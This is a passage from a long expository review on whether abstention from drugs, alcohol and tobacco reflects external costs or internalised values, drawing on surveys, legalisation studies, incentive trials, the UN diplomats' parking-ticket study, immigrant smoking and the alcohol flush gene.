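Manski's reflection problem also applies here, since each student is part of the cohort whose disapproval is supposed to influence them. Keyes and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating the cohort figures from a random 1% of students, whom they left out of the main analysis. They also used the previous cohort's disapproval, measured a year earlier, and got nearly the same result. But neighbouring cohorts have much in common, including the laws they grew up under, so neither check rules out a shared cause.

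One finding counts against the simplest version of the cost-based explanation. A change in the law or in policing affects students of every age at once, so its effect should appear as a difference between survey years. When Keyes and colleagues included both cohort disapproval and survey-year disapproval in the same model, only cohort disapproval remained a significant predictor. They caution that the two measures are too closely correlated, at 0.78, to separate fully.

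A cohort's disapproval may in turn depend on how much harm it has seen drugs do. According to the Monitoring the Future researchers, children who grow up when drug use is low see few people come to harm, so they learn less fear of drugs than the cohort before them, and use can rise again. The researchers call this *generational forgetting*. If they are right, a learned aversion can fade across a population even when no individual loses theirs.

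### Disapproval as evidence of danger

According to Bachman and colleagues, people learn that a drug is harmful and then come to disapprove of it. Disapproval can also lead people to believe that a drug is harmful. A child whose parents are horrified by a drug may reasonably conclude that it is dangerous.

Fleary, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *Parent and Peer Influence on Recreational Use of Pain Medication*, surveyed 465 American college students, most of them 18 or 19. The students rated how strongly their parents and peers would disapprove if they took painkillers to get high or used marijuana, and how likely they themselves would be to get sick or hurt. About 29% had used marijuana, while 13% had taken over-the-counter painkillers and 11% prescription painkillers to get high.

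| Drug | Parents' disapproval and perceived risk | Peers' disapproval and perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Prescription painkillers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Over-the-counter painkillers | Not significant | 0.52 |

The coefficients are standardised, and each is adjusted for the other group's disapproval. Students who expected more disapproval thought the drug was more dangerous, and those who thought it was more dangerous were less likely to have used it. Peers' disapproval also predicted abstinence independently of perceived risk.

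A student in this study who says she avoids painkillers because they could make her ill is citing a cost. But she may believe they could make her ill because her friends disapprove of taking them. A researcher who classified her answer as a cost would miss the moral judgement behind it, though that judgement would be her friends' and not necessarily her own.

The study cannot establish that disapproval came first, because the students answered all the questions in one sitting. The students also reported what they thought others would feel, and a student who already thinks a drug is dangerous will tend to assume her parents would object to it. One result suggests that drug use can lead to disapproval. Among students who had misused painkillers, those with more disapproving parents were more likely to have used marijuana. Fleary and colleagues suggest that some parents may have been reacting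 to their children's drug use.

Royzman and colleagues' incest study suggested that people can also conclude an act is harmful because they themselves disapprove of it, not only because other people do.

*ELSA 2016 Cohort*, a survey of 4,083 Argentine college freshmen, suggests that perceived risk and peers' approval each help predict how often students use marijuana. In an analysis that included both, peers' approval had coefficients of 0.31 for women and 0.32 for men, compared with −0.19 and −0.22 for perceived risk. But friends' approval is closer to an absence of stigma than to the student's own judgement, so this doesn't separate costs from values either.

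### Strict laws and strong norms in Japan

In Japan, nearly everything that might deter a teenager from using drugs is present at once. *Trends in lifetime controlled drug use and associated risk factors* (Mizuno, Inoura and colleagues, 2025) analysed four national surveys covering a total of 214,011 junior high school students aged 12 to 15. In 2024, about one student in 1,000 had ever used marijuana. Among American 8th graders, who are of similar age, the figure was about one in eight in 2025, according to Miech and colleagues.

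| Japanese students aged 12 to 15 | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used a controlled drug | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Have received an offer of drugs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Think drugs would be easy to get | 13.9% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Have a permissive attitude to drug use | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Drug use fell even though more students had been offered drugs. Mizuno and colleagues suggest that teenagers may be turning drugs down because of "strong internalized norms" and greater awareness of health. They also credit strict criminal laws, school prevention programmes, social disapproval and stigma, but don't estimate how much each contributes. They say their study cannot establish causes and did not measure factors such as enforcement.

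The fall in use is hard to attribute to changing values, because about 98% of students opposed drug use in both 2016 and 2024 (last row of the table). Firm convictions could help explain why use is so low in Japan, but not why it fell by more than half while attitudes stayed the same. The belief that drugs are easy to get did decline over this period. The whole drop in use also came between the 2018 and 2022 surveys, a gap that included the pandemic, when friends had less contact, at least for a time.

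As with religion in the American surveys, attitudes were much better at predicting which students used drugs. Japanese students with a permissive attitude had about seven times the odds of having used a drug, even after Mizuno and colleagues controlled for drug offers, perceived access, and alcohol and tobacco use. Some of these students may have become more permissive after trying a drug.

Only 832 students in the four surveys reported any drug use. The researchers corrected about 0.1% of answers because they contradicted other answers, and that share is half the rate of drug use they found in 2024. Where the law is strict and the stigma is strong, students also have good reason to deny having used drugs, even in an anonymous questionnaire.

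Most Japanese students have always faced high external costs for using drugs. The very low rate of drug use in Japan, like the American abstention figures, therefore doesn't by itself favour either explanation.

### How smoking became a moral matter

Tobacco is a clearer case of a belief about harm turning into a moral judgement, partly because it happened within living memory. In the 1950s, many Americans saw smoking as a matter of taste. In 1964 the Surgeon General reported that it caused lung cancer, and later research found that it also harmed people nearby. By the end of the century, many people thought worse of a person for smoking.

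Rozin and Singh (1999), in *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking in the United States*, called this process *moralisation*, the conversion of a preference into a value. They surveyed college students, their parents and their grandparents, and found that disgust at smoking was more closely related to moral objections than to beliefs about its effects on health. In earlier work on vegetarians, Rozin had similarly found that people who avoided meat for moral reasons tended to find it more disgusting than people who avoided it for their health.

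Disgust might help identify people whose avoidance no longer depends on the external cost that started it, and who would refuse even a harmless cigarette. Cigarettes stayed legal for adults while Americans came to see smoking as wrong, so that change did not require a criminal ban.

Rozin and Singh did not follow people as their views changed, so evidence of how those changes happened has to come from other sources. Some moral objections to smoking are also still about an external cost, the harm to other people who breathe the smoke. A person with this objection might not object to someone who smokes far from anyone else.

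### Condemning drugs to protect a way of life

Kurzban, Dukes and Weeden (2010), in *Sex, Drugs and Moral Goals*, proposed a different origin for moral views about drugs, which is people's sexual strategies. Some people invest heavily in one long-term partner, while others prefer more casual relationships. The first group has more to lose when people around them are promiscuous, because a partner may stray. Since people associate recreational drugs with casual sex, those who depend on commitment have an interest in condemning drugs, whether or not they are aware of it.

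If this is right, attitudes to sex should predict attitudes to drugs better than religion or politics does. Kurzban and colleagues found this among both students and internet users. Religious and conservative people condemned drugs more, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for sexual attitudes. An upbringing that was strict about both sex and drugs could produce the same pattern, although a later twin study suggests that genes explain part of the link.

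On this view, perceived risk and disapproval would also be correlated because people condemn drugs first, for reasons they may not recognise, and then cite the health risks, since these sound more persuasive to others.

The theory is better at explaining who condemns drugs than why condemnation rises and falls. Strong disapproval of regular marijuana use rose by 25 points among American high school seniors between 1978 and 1986, and teenagers' sexual strategies are unlikely to have changed that quickly. The theory also explains little about disapproval of cigarettes, which people associate much less with casual sex.

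Kurzban and colleagues point to a weakness in the surveys. Monitoring the Future asks students whether they disapprove of *other people* using marijuana. A man who condemns drugs because he worries about his wife at parties has a reason to want others to abstain, but not to abstain himself. Students who disapproved strongly used very little marijuana, so most of them did not object only to other people's use. Asking students separately whether it would be wrong for *them* to use it would show how many hold themselves to the same rule.

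## Cases in which a cost was removed

Students' beliefs about a drug are only weak evidence of what they would do if one of its costs were removed. Sometimes a cost is actually removed, and researchers can then apply the cost-removal test to events instead of opinions. Nobody has made cocaine harmless or free of stigma, so the real cases are partial, and most involve cannabis, alcohol or nicotine.

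### The rebound that did not come

Pandemic restrictions temporarily raised the external costs of drug use for many American teenagers. From March 2020 they were at home with their parents, saw little of their friends and had fewer chances to get drugs. If the restrictions alone had been holding drug use down, it should have returned to its old level after students went back to school.

Monitoring the Future allows an unusually clean comparison because the researchers finished the 2020 survey before 15 March, when national social distancing began. *Monitoring the Future National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Patrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that between that survey and the next, past-year use of cannabis and of nicotine vapes fell by the largest amounts ever recorded in all three grades, as did alcohol use in 10th and 12th grade. Judging by the vaping figures, the declines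 have lasted well.

| Vaped nicotine in the past year | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th grade | 10% | 17% | 10% | 9% |
| 10th grade | 16% | 31% | 15% | 14% |
| 12th grade | 19% | 35% | 21% | 20% |

Past-year cannabis use among 8th graders dropped from 11% in 2020 to 7% or 8% and stayed there. In 10th and 12th grade it kept falling after 2021, and the 2025 figures of 16% and 26% were the lowest in three decades. The University of Michigan's *Missing rebound* reports that Richard Miech, who leads the survey, and many others in the field had expected at least a partial rebound.

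The federal household survey that Shastri covered also found that the number of 12- to 17-year-olds starting to drink, vape or use marijuana fell between 2021 and 2025. A separate federal survey put marijuana use among high school students at 12.9%, an all-time low (Angell, 2026, *Teen Marijuana Use Hits All-Time Low As More States Legalize It*).

Cannabis is the best test of the three substances because past-year use had stayed within a few percentage points for twenty years before it dropped, which makes the drop hard to explain as part of an older trend. Alcohol use had been falling since the late 1990s and might have kept falling without the pandemic. Vaping had surged between 2017 and 2019, so it had no stable earlier level for comparison.

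The age pattern gives a clue to what caused the initial fall. *Tobacco, Alcohol, Cannabis, and Other Drug Use in the US* compared 2020 with the previous four years and found marked reductions in use at ages 13 to 20, but mixed results among older people. Adults lived through the same pandemic, but they did not have parents watching them and depended less on school to meet people. Many adults reported using substances to cope with the stress. *Substance Use Among Youth During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of 49 studies, also found a general decline among young people and attributed it to less time with friends and less access to drugs.

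### Why teenage drug use stayed low

Perhaps some teenagers discovered during the lockdowns that they preferred life without drugs, and their values changed. If so, their beliefs about danger changed surprisingly late. In 2021, the year use fell so steeply, 22% of 12th graders saw great risk in regular cannabis use, the lowest share the survey had recorded. By 2025 the share had risen to 39%. A growing fear of cannabis can't have caused the fall, although it may now be helping to keep use down.

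Use changed before perceived risk did, the reverse of the order in the 1990s. This looks more like the experiments with forbidden toys, in which a boy who saw himself ignoring a robot may have concluded that he didn't much want it. A student who has gone through high school without using cannabis, and whose friends haven't used it either, may similarly decide that it is a bad idea. But the share who saw great risk in *occasional* use, which is what most students would be considering, rose only from 13% to 16%.

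Students could also have come to disapprove of drugs without thinking them more dangerous. But a general turn against nicotine seems unlikely, since nicotine pouch use has been rising. About 10% of 12th graders had tried pouches by 2025, up from 7% a year earlier, although that increase could be chance. Pouches are easy to hide, and a student can use one alone.

Changed friendships and habits explain more of the evidence. Miech and colleagues suggest that the pandemic broke up the groups in which older students introduce younger ones to drugs. This would explain the 2025 results for 8th graders, who were in about third grade when the pandemic began. Few of them would have been using drugs in 2020, so the lockdowns are unlikely to have interrupted a habit. But the behaviour of the students ahead of them had changed by the time they reached 8th grade.

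A variation on the earlier model of stigma shows how long this effect could last. Suppose a class's reluctance to use cannabis equals a baseline of its own plus a fraction *b* of the reluctance in the class ahead. Extra reluctance that arises in a single year is then multiplied by *b* with each new class. After four years, 41% of it is left if *b* is 0.8, but only 6% if *b* is 0.5. The influence of older students could therefore delay a rebound for years, but there should be some sign of one by now. Cannabis use in the upper grades kept falling instead, so something else must be adding to the effect.

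The pattern among heavy users also points to social habits. Daily nicotine vaping among 12th graders was 5.4% in 2021 and 5.5% in 2025, even though vaping overall fell markedly. The decline was therefore mostly in light and moderate use, and light and moderate users are the most likely to vape because somebody at a party hands them a device. The pattern also fits the values explanation, if students who were already dependent found it harder to act on a change in their values.

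Some costs also outlasted the lockdowns. The US Food and Drug Administration has prohibited every flavour except tobacco and menthol in vaping cartridges. News reports around 2020 linked cannabis vaping to lung injuries and deaths, and Miech and colleagues think the alarm may have persisted. The share of 12th graders who saw great risk in regular cannabis vaping rose from 31% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Lasting scarcity can also have a large effect. Past-year use of prescription opioids among 12th graders fell from 9% in 2011 to 2% in 2025. This followed a decline in how easy students thought the drugs were to get, not a change in perceived risk. But scarcity is a less natural explanation for cannabis, because more states were opening legal shops for adults.

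The online social life that Douglas Smith described is more an alternative to drug use than a cost of it. Like the rats that never returned to a punished route once they had another way to the food, teenagers who learned in 2020 to spend their evenings with friends online may have had little reason to go back.

When people's social lives returned, some of the drug use returned too. In *On the rise or a return to pre-pandemic levels?*, an online survey of adolescents and young adults, participants recalled drinking more in the summers of 2020 and 2021 than in the preceding springs. They reported no such change in their use of nicotine or illicit drugs. Nearly half said alcohol makes social gatherings more entertaining.

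The evidence favours changed friendships and habits as the explanation, probably with some help from the costs that remained. This is a problem for the cost-removal test, which assumes that people who could now use a drug are choosing not to. A 14-year-old whose friends don't have any cannabis may never have had to choose. She could keep abstaining after every restriction had ended, and that wouldn't reveal much about her values.

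### Whether attitudes follow the law

Cannabis legalisation is a poor test of how removing a cost affects teenagers, because they still can't buy the drug legally. It is more useful for testing whether a change in the law changes what young people think about cannabis. If it does, some of what looks like conviction depends on the threat of punishment, or at least on the official disapproval that comes with a ban.

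Colorado voters legalised cannabis for adults in 2012 and let each community decide whether to allow shops, which opened in 2014. *High school student cannabis use and perceptions towards cannabis in southcentral Colorado* (Peters and Foust, 2019) compared three communities that allowed shops with four that did not, using surveys of 3,649 students in 2013 and 2,696 in 2015 from the same 12 high schools.

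| Average answer | Shops allowed, 2013 | Shops allowed, 2015 | No shops, 2013 | No shops, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it is to use cannabis (1 = very wrong, 4 = not wrong at all) | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Use in the past 30 days (1 = none, 6 = 40 times or more) | 1.97 | 1.88 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Students in the communities with shops already held more permissive views of cannabis in 2013, before any shop had opened, than students in the other communities. They also already used more cannabis and saw less risk in it. After the shops opened, both groups moved slightly towards thinking cannabis was wrong, and their changes differed by about 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A researcher who had only the 2015 answers might mistakenly conclude that the shops had taught students to think cannabis was acceptable.

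Peters and Foust suggest that the students were mirroring the adults around them. In a town where most adults see little harm in cannabis, people vote for shops or elect councillors who will allow them, and teenagers pick up the same views at home. The permissive law and the permissive teenagers then go together even if the law doesn't influence anyone's opinion. In a stricter town, the adults' values lead to both the ban and the teenagers' disapproval. Anyone who compares places with different laws will therefore attribute the effect of the adults' values to the law.

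Peters and Foust cite a study of 45 states from 1991 to 2011, in which Johnson, Hodgkin and Harris found that teenagers in states with medical cannabis laws used more cannabis than teenagers elsewhere. But use did not rise after a state passed such a law, and if anything, teenagers became less likely to use cannabis.

The Colorado comparison tests the effect of shops more than that of the law itself, because adults could legally possess cannabis in all seven communities by 2013. The 2012 vote may also have changed opinions everywhere before the first survey. And the comparison covers only a year of open shops, whereas students' disapproval of alcohol changed over most of a decade after the drinking age rose.

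Perceived risk may respond sooner than moral judgement does. In statewide results for the same two years, which Peters and Foust summarise, Brooks-Russell and colleagues found that Colorado students thought regular cannabis use less risky in 2015 than in 2013, but no less wrong. If students disapprove of cannabis because they think it dangerous, their disapproval should eventually fall as perceived risk falls. If it never does, it no longer depends on their belief about harm.

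Canada legalised cannabis for adults in October 2018. *Changes in patterns of use and perceptions of cannabis among students* (Goodman, Srugo and colleagues, 2025) analysed five national surveys with a total of 264,558 students in grades 7 to 12. The share who saw moderate or great risk in regularly smoking cannabis fell from 76.3% in 2014–15 to 72.2% in 2023–24. The share who thought cannabis was easy to get rose from 41.4% to 49.2%. Past-year use did not change significantly overall.

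A drop of four points in a decade is small for so large a change in the law, and some of it may have had other causes. Goodman and colleagues surveyed different students each time and had no comparison group outside Canada. They also reported perceived risk but not disapproval, so their results don't show whether Canadian students came to see cannabis use as less wrong.

Mital and Nguyen (2025), in *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use*, studied Canada's later decision to allow the sale of cannabis sweets, drinks and extracts. They associated it with a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the share of students who saw moderate or great harm in occasional smoking. Views of regular smoking did not change significantly. The new law may have changed opinions mainly where students had been less certain, since hardly anyone needs the law to judge whether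 smoking cannabis every day is a good idea.

According to *Perceptions of cannabis use risk to mental health among youth*, the share of young Canadians who thought cannabis posed no risk to mental health did not change significantly between the surveys just before and just after legalisation, in August 2018 and August 2019. In England, which did not legalise cannabis, the share rose from 3.7% to 5.3% between 2017 and early 2020.

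Adults may be easier to persuade. *The Impact of Recreational Cannabis Legalization on Cannabis Use and Associated Outcomes* describes a Californian study in which adults rated cannabis as slightly harmful to mental health before legalisation and a month afterwards, but as slightly beneficial after six months. Legalisation can also make cannabis seem more harmful, by prompting health warnings. Some researchers covered in *Navigating the Grey Zone* argued that it had made young people more aware of the harms.

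Long-run American data are consistent with at most a weak effect of legalisation on how risky teenagers think cannabis is. The share of 12th graders who saw great risk in regular use fell from 58% in 2000 to 22% in 2021, while one state after another legalised the drug. But it then rose to 39% while still more states legalised, so the law can't be the main influence on perceived risk.

### When treatment programmes stop paying

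In *contingency management*, treatment programmes reward people for staying off drugs, typically with vouchers or prizes for each urine sample that tests negative. Losing the reward is an external cost of using the drug. That cost disappears when the programme ends, and a laboratory test can then show whether the person is still abstaining. Testing avoids the problem of students who hide their drug use.

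*Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund et al., 2021) combined 23 randomised trials of rewards for abstinence in people with stimulant, opioid or multiple drug use disorders. It used urine tests taken up to a year after the rewards had stopped, with a median of 24 weeks according to CHCS (2025), a US health policy organisation. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high in the groups that had received rewards as in those that had received other treatment (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.44).

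If 30% of the comparison group were abstinent at the follow-up, an odds ratio of 1.22 would put the rewarded group at about 34%, with a confidence interval from just over 30% to 38%. The lasting benefit is therefore real but modest, and it could be very small. But the comparison was demanding, because many people in the other groups were receiving cognitive behavioural therapy or another established treatment.

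The result counts against the worry that incentives weaken people's own motives, as payment did in some of the experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed. If rewards had done this to people trying to quit, the rewarded groups should have done worse than the others once the rewards ended, but they did slightly better.

Ginley and colleagues also tested 18 features of the programmes and found that longer treatment led to more lasting abstinence. Carla's longer time under a cost had the same effect in the worked example. But with that many tests, one feature will often appear to matter by chance.

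Individual trials show that people respond differently when the rewards end. *Bupropion Slow Release vs Placebo With Adaptive Incentives for Cocaine Use Disorder* reports a trial in people who were taking methadone for opioid addiction and also used cocaine. They could earn incentives for 20 weeks while taking either the antidepressant bupropion or a placebo. In the last week of incentives, 57.5% of the placebo group were abstaining from cocaine, but only 35% were four weeks later. In the bupropion group, 65% were abstaining at both times.

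The incentives therefore seem to have been necessary for about a fifth of the placebo group. Bupropion may have reduced the appeal of cocaine enough for people to manage without the incentives, which would have changed neither their values nor the external costs. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the drug made no significant difference over the trial as a whole.

*Using a pragmatically adapted, low-cost contingency management intervention to promote heroin abstinence* reports a British trial that compared rewards for abstaining from heroin, rewards for turning up to appointments on time, and usual care. At follow-up, an estimated 44% of people rewarded for abstinence, 45% of those rewarded for attendance and 37% of those given usual care tested negative for heroin, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because the two rewarded groups did about equally well,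 any lasting effect of the rewards may have come from keeping people in treatment rather than from teaching them to value being off heroin.

The people in all these trials were already dependent. They know what the drug feels like and many crave it, so they are more like the rats that went back to cocaine or alcohol once they were away from the shocks. Anna has never had such a craving, so a high relapse rate among patients wouldn't show that she would start using cocaine if her employer stopped testing for it.

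### Why neither outcome is decisive

Suppose a patient is still off cocaine a year after the rewards stopped. A negative urine test doesn't show why. He may have wanted to quit all along, for the sake of his children. The months of rewards may have made him dislike cocaine, in which case a past cost has become part of what he values. Or he may have found a job while he was abstinent and now be afraid of losing it, in which case a new cost has replaced the old one.

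A rise in use is just as ambiguous. Among Canadian girls in grades 7 to 12, past-year cannabis use rose from 16.2% in 2014–15 to 19.8% in 2023–24, while use among boys stayed at 16.8%. Goodman and colleagues suggest that more liberal laws may have reduced the stigma. If so, some girls may have already wanted to use cannabis but held back because of what people would think, as the cost-based explanation predicts. Others may have sincerely thought it was wrong and changed their minds as the people around them became more accepting. Goodman and colleagues also suggest that more girls may have been using cannabis to cope with poor mental health, which would mean that its appeal had grown.

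How soon drug use rises after a cost is removed gives a little evidence about why people had abstained. Values seldom change much in a month, so the people in the cocaine trial who relapsed within four weeks were probably abstaining for the incentives. A rise over several years, like the one among Canadian girls, leaves more time for values to change, but it could also come from a learned aversion wearing off, as Carla's did in the year after the cost disappeared.

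Following the same people over time would help more. Most of the surveys here questioned different students each time, so they can't show whether those who began using cannabis had once objected to it. Before a new law took effect, researchers could ask abstainers whether they thought using the drug was wrong and whether they would be glad to lose their reluctance. They could then ask about both opinions, and about drug use, every few months. Someone who said from the start that only the law was stopping her, and who began using as soon as it changed, would be a clear case of cost-based avoidance. If she had instead objected to the drug at first, then stopped objecting and began using a year later, that would suggest her value had eroded.

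## People with different pasts who face the same costs

Instead of removing a cost, researchers can use a history comparison, which compares people who face the same cost now and differ only in their pasts. Few places put people with very different pasts under the same rules, and one of the clearest cases involves parking.

### Diplomats whom New York could not fine

Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could ignore parking tickets because diplomatic immunity protected them from penalties. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, with fines totaling over $18 million.

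*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses these tickets to separate norms from enforcement. The two usually go together, since a country that cares little about corruption may also do little to punish it. In New York, diplomats from 149 countries were all equally free from punishment. Parking was also about equally scarce for everyone, because 87% of missions were within a mile of the UN complex.

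Fisman and Miguel compared each country's unpaid tickets with a 1998 corruption index based mainly on surveys of experts and investors. The average score is about 0, and higher scores mean more corruption.

| Country | Corruption score | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
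| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Ecuador | 0.74 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from a country with Norway's score had about 80% fewer violations than those from a country with Nigeria's, after adjusting for the size of the mission. National income did not explain the difference, as it would have if rich countries had simply rented more parking spaces. The pattern also held for tickets issued late at night and away from the UN, which were unlikely to be work-related. If punishment were the only deterrent, diplomats from every country should have parked wherever they liked.

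Corruption at home still predicted parking violations only weakly, with a raw correlation of 0.18. Kuwait had by far the most tickets but a fairly low corruption score. Ecuador had a high corruption score and no unpaid tickets, but it had only nine diplomats, and the UN gives each mission two legal parking spaces.

In the autumn of 2002 New York City gained the power to remove diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and diplomats' parking violations fell by more than 98%. In Fisman and Miguel's model, enforcement cut violations by a factor of about 80, while going from Nigeria to Norway cut them by a factor of about 5. These factors depend on which changes are compared, and a small fine would presumably have reduced violations less than the loss of plates did.

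Diplomats from more corrupt countries still had proportionally more tickets after 2002, but the gap between Nigeria and Norway had shrunk from 59 tickets a year to less than one. The high present cost hid most of the difference their pasts made, as it did for Ben and Carla.

The norms also seem to have weakened in New York. Diplomats broke the rules more often the longer they stayed, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from very few violations. Fisman and Miguel put the average increase at 8.4% for each extra month. However, their regression table measures time in logarithms, which would imply an increase of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled. Like Carla, some of these diplomats may have been losing an aversion once they no longer faced penalties. Others may have always wanted to park illegally but needed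 time to believe they wouldn't be punished.

A Norwegian diplomat might also have behaved well for fear of trouble at home, which would be a present cost. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, few of them about the conduct of a country's own diplomats. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner than others. A former city official who had dealt with the missions said they rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking violations. Punishment at home is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Fisman and Miguel accept that they cannot rule it out. They also could not rigorously check whether the more corrupt countries had sent their more corrupt officials.

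Parking is in one way a better test of norms than cocaine, because nearly everyone who drives in Midtown Manhattan sometimes wants to stop in a loading zone. A diplomat who never does is probably resisting the temptation, whereas Anna may avoid cocaine only because she doesn't want it.

### Smoking among immigrants

Immigrants allow a similar comparison for tobacco, since people from many countries face the same cigarette prices and smoking laws once they live in the same place.

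Christopoulou and Lillard (2015), in *Is Smoking Behavior Culturally Determined?*, studied people of British descent in Australia, South Africa and the United States. They used people's recollections of when they had started and stopped smoking to reconstruct how common smoking had been in Britain for each generation at each age. These rates predicted whether the children of British immigrants smoked, even though the children had grown up elsewhere, but did not predict smoking among other immigrants or natives of the same countries. Smoking rose and fell in many countries at about the same time, but if the British rates had only reflected a worldwide trend, such as a response to news about lung cancer, they should have predicted smoking in the other groups too.

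Ghanaians in Europe have kept only part of the smoking pattern found in Ghana. *Smoking prevalence differs by location of residence among Ghanaians* compared people in Ghana with Ghanaians in London, Amsterdam and Berlin. Smoking was far rarer among the migrants than among Europeans overall, and almost no Ghanaian women smoked in Ghana or London. But among the migrants, smoking was most common in Berlin and least common in London, the same order as the national rates for men of 33% in Germany, 29% in the Netherlands and 22% in the UK. Among first-generation migrants who smoked, more than half of the men and most of the women had started in Europe.

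Lower prices or easier access in the new country could explain an increase like this without any change in norms, but they explain the differences between men and women less well. Reiss, Lehnhardt and Razum (2015), in *Factors associated with smoking in immigrants from non-western to western countries*, reviewed 27 studies, most of which looked at *acculturation*, or how far immigrants had adopted the ways of their new country. Many men and few women smoked among less acculturated immigrants, while smoking was less common in men and more common in women among those who were more acculturated. Rice University's *US immigration is associated with rise in smoking among Latinos and Asians* (2014) also links moving to the United States with more smoking among Latino and Asian women. A change in price should push both sexes in the same direction, so opposite changes suggest that each sex was moving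 towards what the new country expected of it.

If norms take years to absorb, people who emigrated as adults should keep more of their home country's pattern. *How immigrants adapt their smoking behaviour* found signs of this among Turkish immigrants in Germany and the Netherlands. Those who had left Turkey as adults seemed to keep its smoking pattern, while those who had left young seemed to adapt to their new country. Among Ghanaian men in Europe, however, smoking was not related to age at migration or length of stay.

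These comparisons are weaker than the one in New York, partly because immigrants chose to move, and people who leave a country may never have held its norms as firmly as those who stay. Christopoulou and Lillard studied immigrants' children, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the children were raised by parents who chose to move.

Immigrants also bring much of their old social circle with them, or join a new one like it. A study of Chinese immigrants in Canada, described in *Knowledge, attitudes, and behaviours towards smoking among people with migration experience*, found that stigma discouraged women from smoking and also from seeking help to quit. A woman in Vancouver whose aunts would be ashamed of her for smoking doesn't face the same costs as her Canadian neighbour, even though both pay the same price for cigarettes. If she doesn't smoke, she may have internalised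 the norm, or she may be avoiding her aunts' disapproval. The same ambiguity applies to the children of British immigrants, whose parents could approve or disapprove of smoking at home.

Possible genetic differences also complicate comparisons of drinking. *Biology, Genetics, and Environment* notes that alcohol use disorders are more common among people of South Korean heritage than among those of Chinese or Taiwanese heritage. Confucian teaching recommends moderation in both cultures, but Korean culture also expects men to socialise and drink heavily. According to the review, however, the groups may also differ in how many people have genes that make drinking unpleasant.

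### An inherited cost of drinking

About 36% of East Asians turn red, feel sick and have a racing heart when they drink, according to *The Alcohol Flushing Response* (Brooks, Enoch and colleagues, 2009). The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and the enzyme ALDH2 then turns it into harmless acetate. Many East Asians inherit a variant of the ALDH2 gene that produces an inactive enzyme, so acetaldehyde builds up. One copy of the variant reduces the enzyme's activity more than a hundredfold, and two copies eliminate it.

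This external cost is unusually good to study because nobody chooses it. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of the gene at random, so a brother and sister with the same upbringing can face very different costs of drinking.

The cost is a strong deterrent. *Association of Genetically Determined Aldehyde Dehydrogenase 2 Activity with Diabetic Complications* covers 4,400 Japanese patients, and *ALDH2 p.E504K Variation and Sex Are Major Factors* covers very old Japanese people.

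| | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients who had never been drinkers | 28.8% | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| Very old men who drink | 82.8% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Very old women who drink | 33.7% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

In old age, women without the variant were about as likely to drink as men with one copy, who are prone to the flush. Both groups had grown up in a society that expected men to drink and women not to. Some of the difference between the sexes may be biological, but it is hard to believe that most of it is.

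Customs can also change while the bodily cost stays the same. Higuchi and colleagues (1994) tested stored DNA from Japanese alcoholics and found that the share with one copy of the variant had risen steeply since 1979. *ALDH2 polymorphism and alcohol-related cancers in Asians* extends the series to 2010. The last column below is a rough estimate of how likely someone with one copy was to be among the alcoholics, relative to someone with none. It assumes that the variant was always as common in Japan as among the diabetes patients, of whom 37.6% had one copy and 54.6% had none.

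| Period | Japanese alcoholics with one copy | Risk relative to people with no copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2.5% | 4% |
| 1986 | 8.0% | 13% |
| 1992 | 13.0% | 22% |
| 2006–2010 | 15.4% | 26% |

The variant's frequency cannot have changed much in 13 years, and acetaldehyde was as unpleasant in 1992 as in 1979, but the flush had become a weaker protection against alcoholism. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to the growth of a business culture where people are expected to go out drinking with coworkers after work and group harmony is highly valued.

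This explanation doesn't require anyone's values to have changed. Suppose a drink gives an office worker a pleasure worth 3 and the flush costs him 4. At home he abstains, because drinking would leave him worse off by 1. If refusing a drink from his boss would cost him 2, he drinks at the bar. He may like alcohol no more than before and drink only because refusing would leave him worse off. But the same figures also fit the possibility that he has come to see heavy drinking as part of being a good colleague.

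Comparisons between countries fit the social explanation less neatly. Brooks and colleagues report that 17% of alcoholics in Taiwan had one copy of the variant in 1999, but only 4% of those in Korea did in 2007, although Korean men are under strong pressure to drink. The variant may be less common in Korea, or doctors there may have diagnosed different kinds of patients.

The flush also shows that an aversion can fail to develop. Someone who feels sick after a first beer is in much the same position as the rats that became ill after eating sucrose pellets, and many such people go off beer for good. But some people with one copy become used to acetaldehyde and go on to drink heavily. Their flush can fade too, which is why the questionnaire doctors use asks about the first year or two of drinking as well as the present. Brooks and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports of young people who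 take antihistamines to reduce the redness and keep drinking.

### Twins who disagree about drugs

Genes may influence moral views of drugs as well as the body's response to them. In *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, Karinen and colleagues (2021) asked 8,118 Finnish twins and siblings whether recreational drug use, for example at a party or with friends, was morally wrong.

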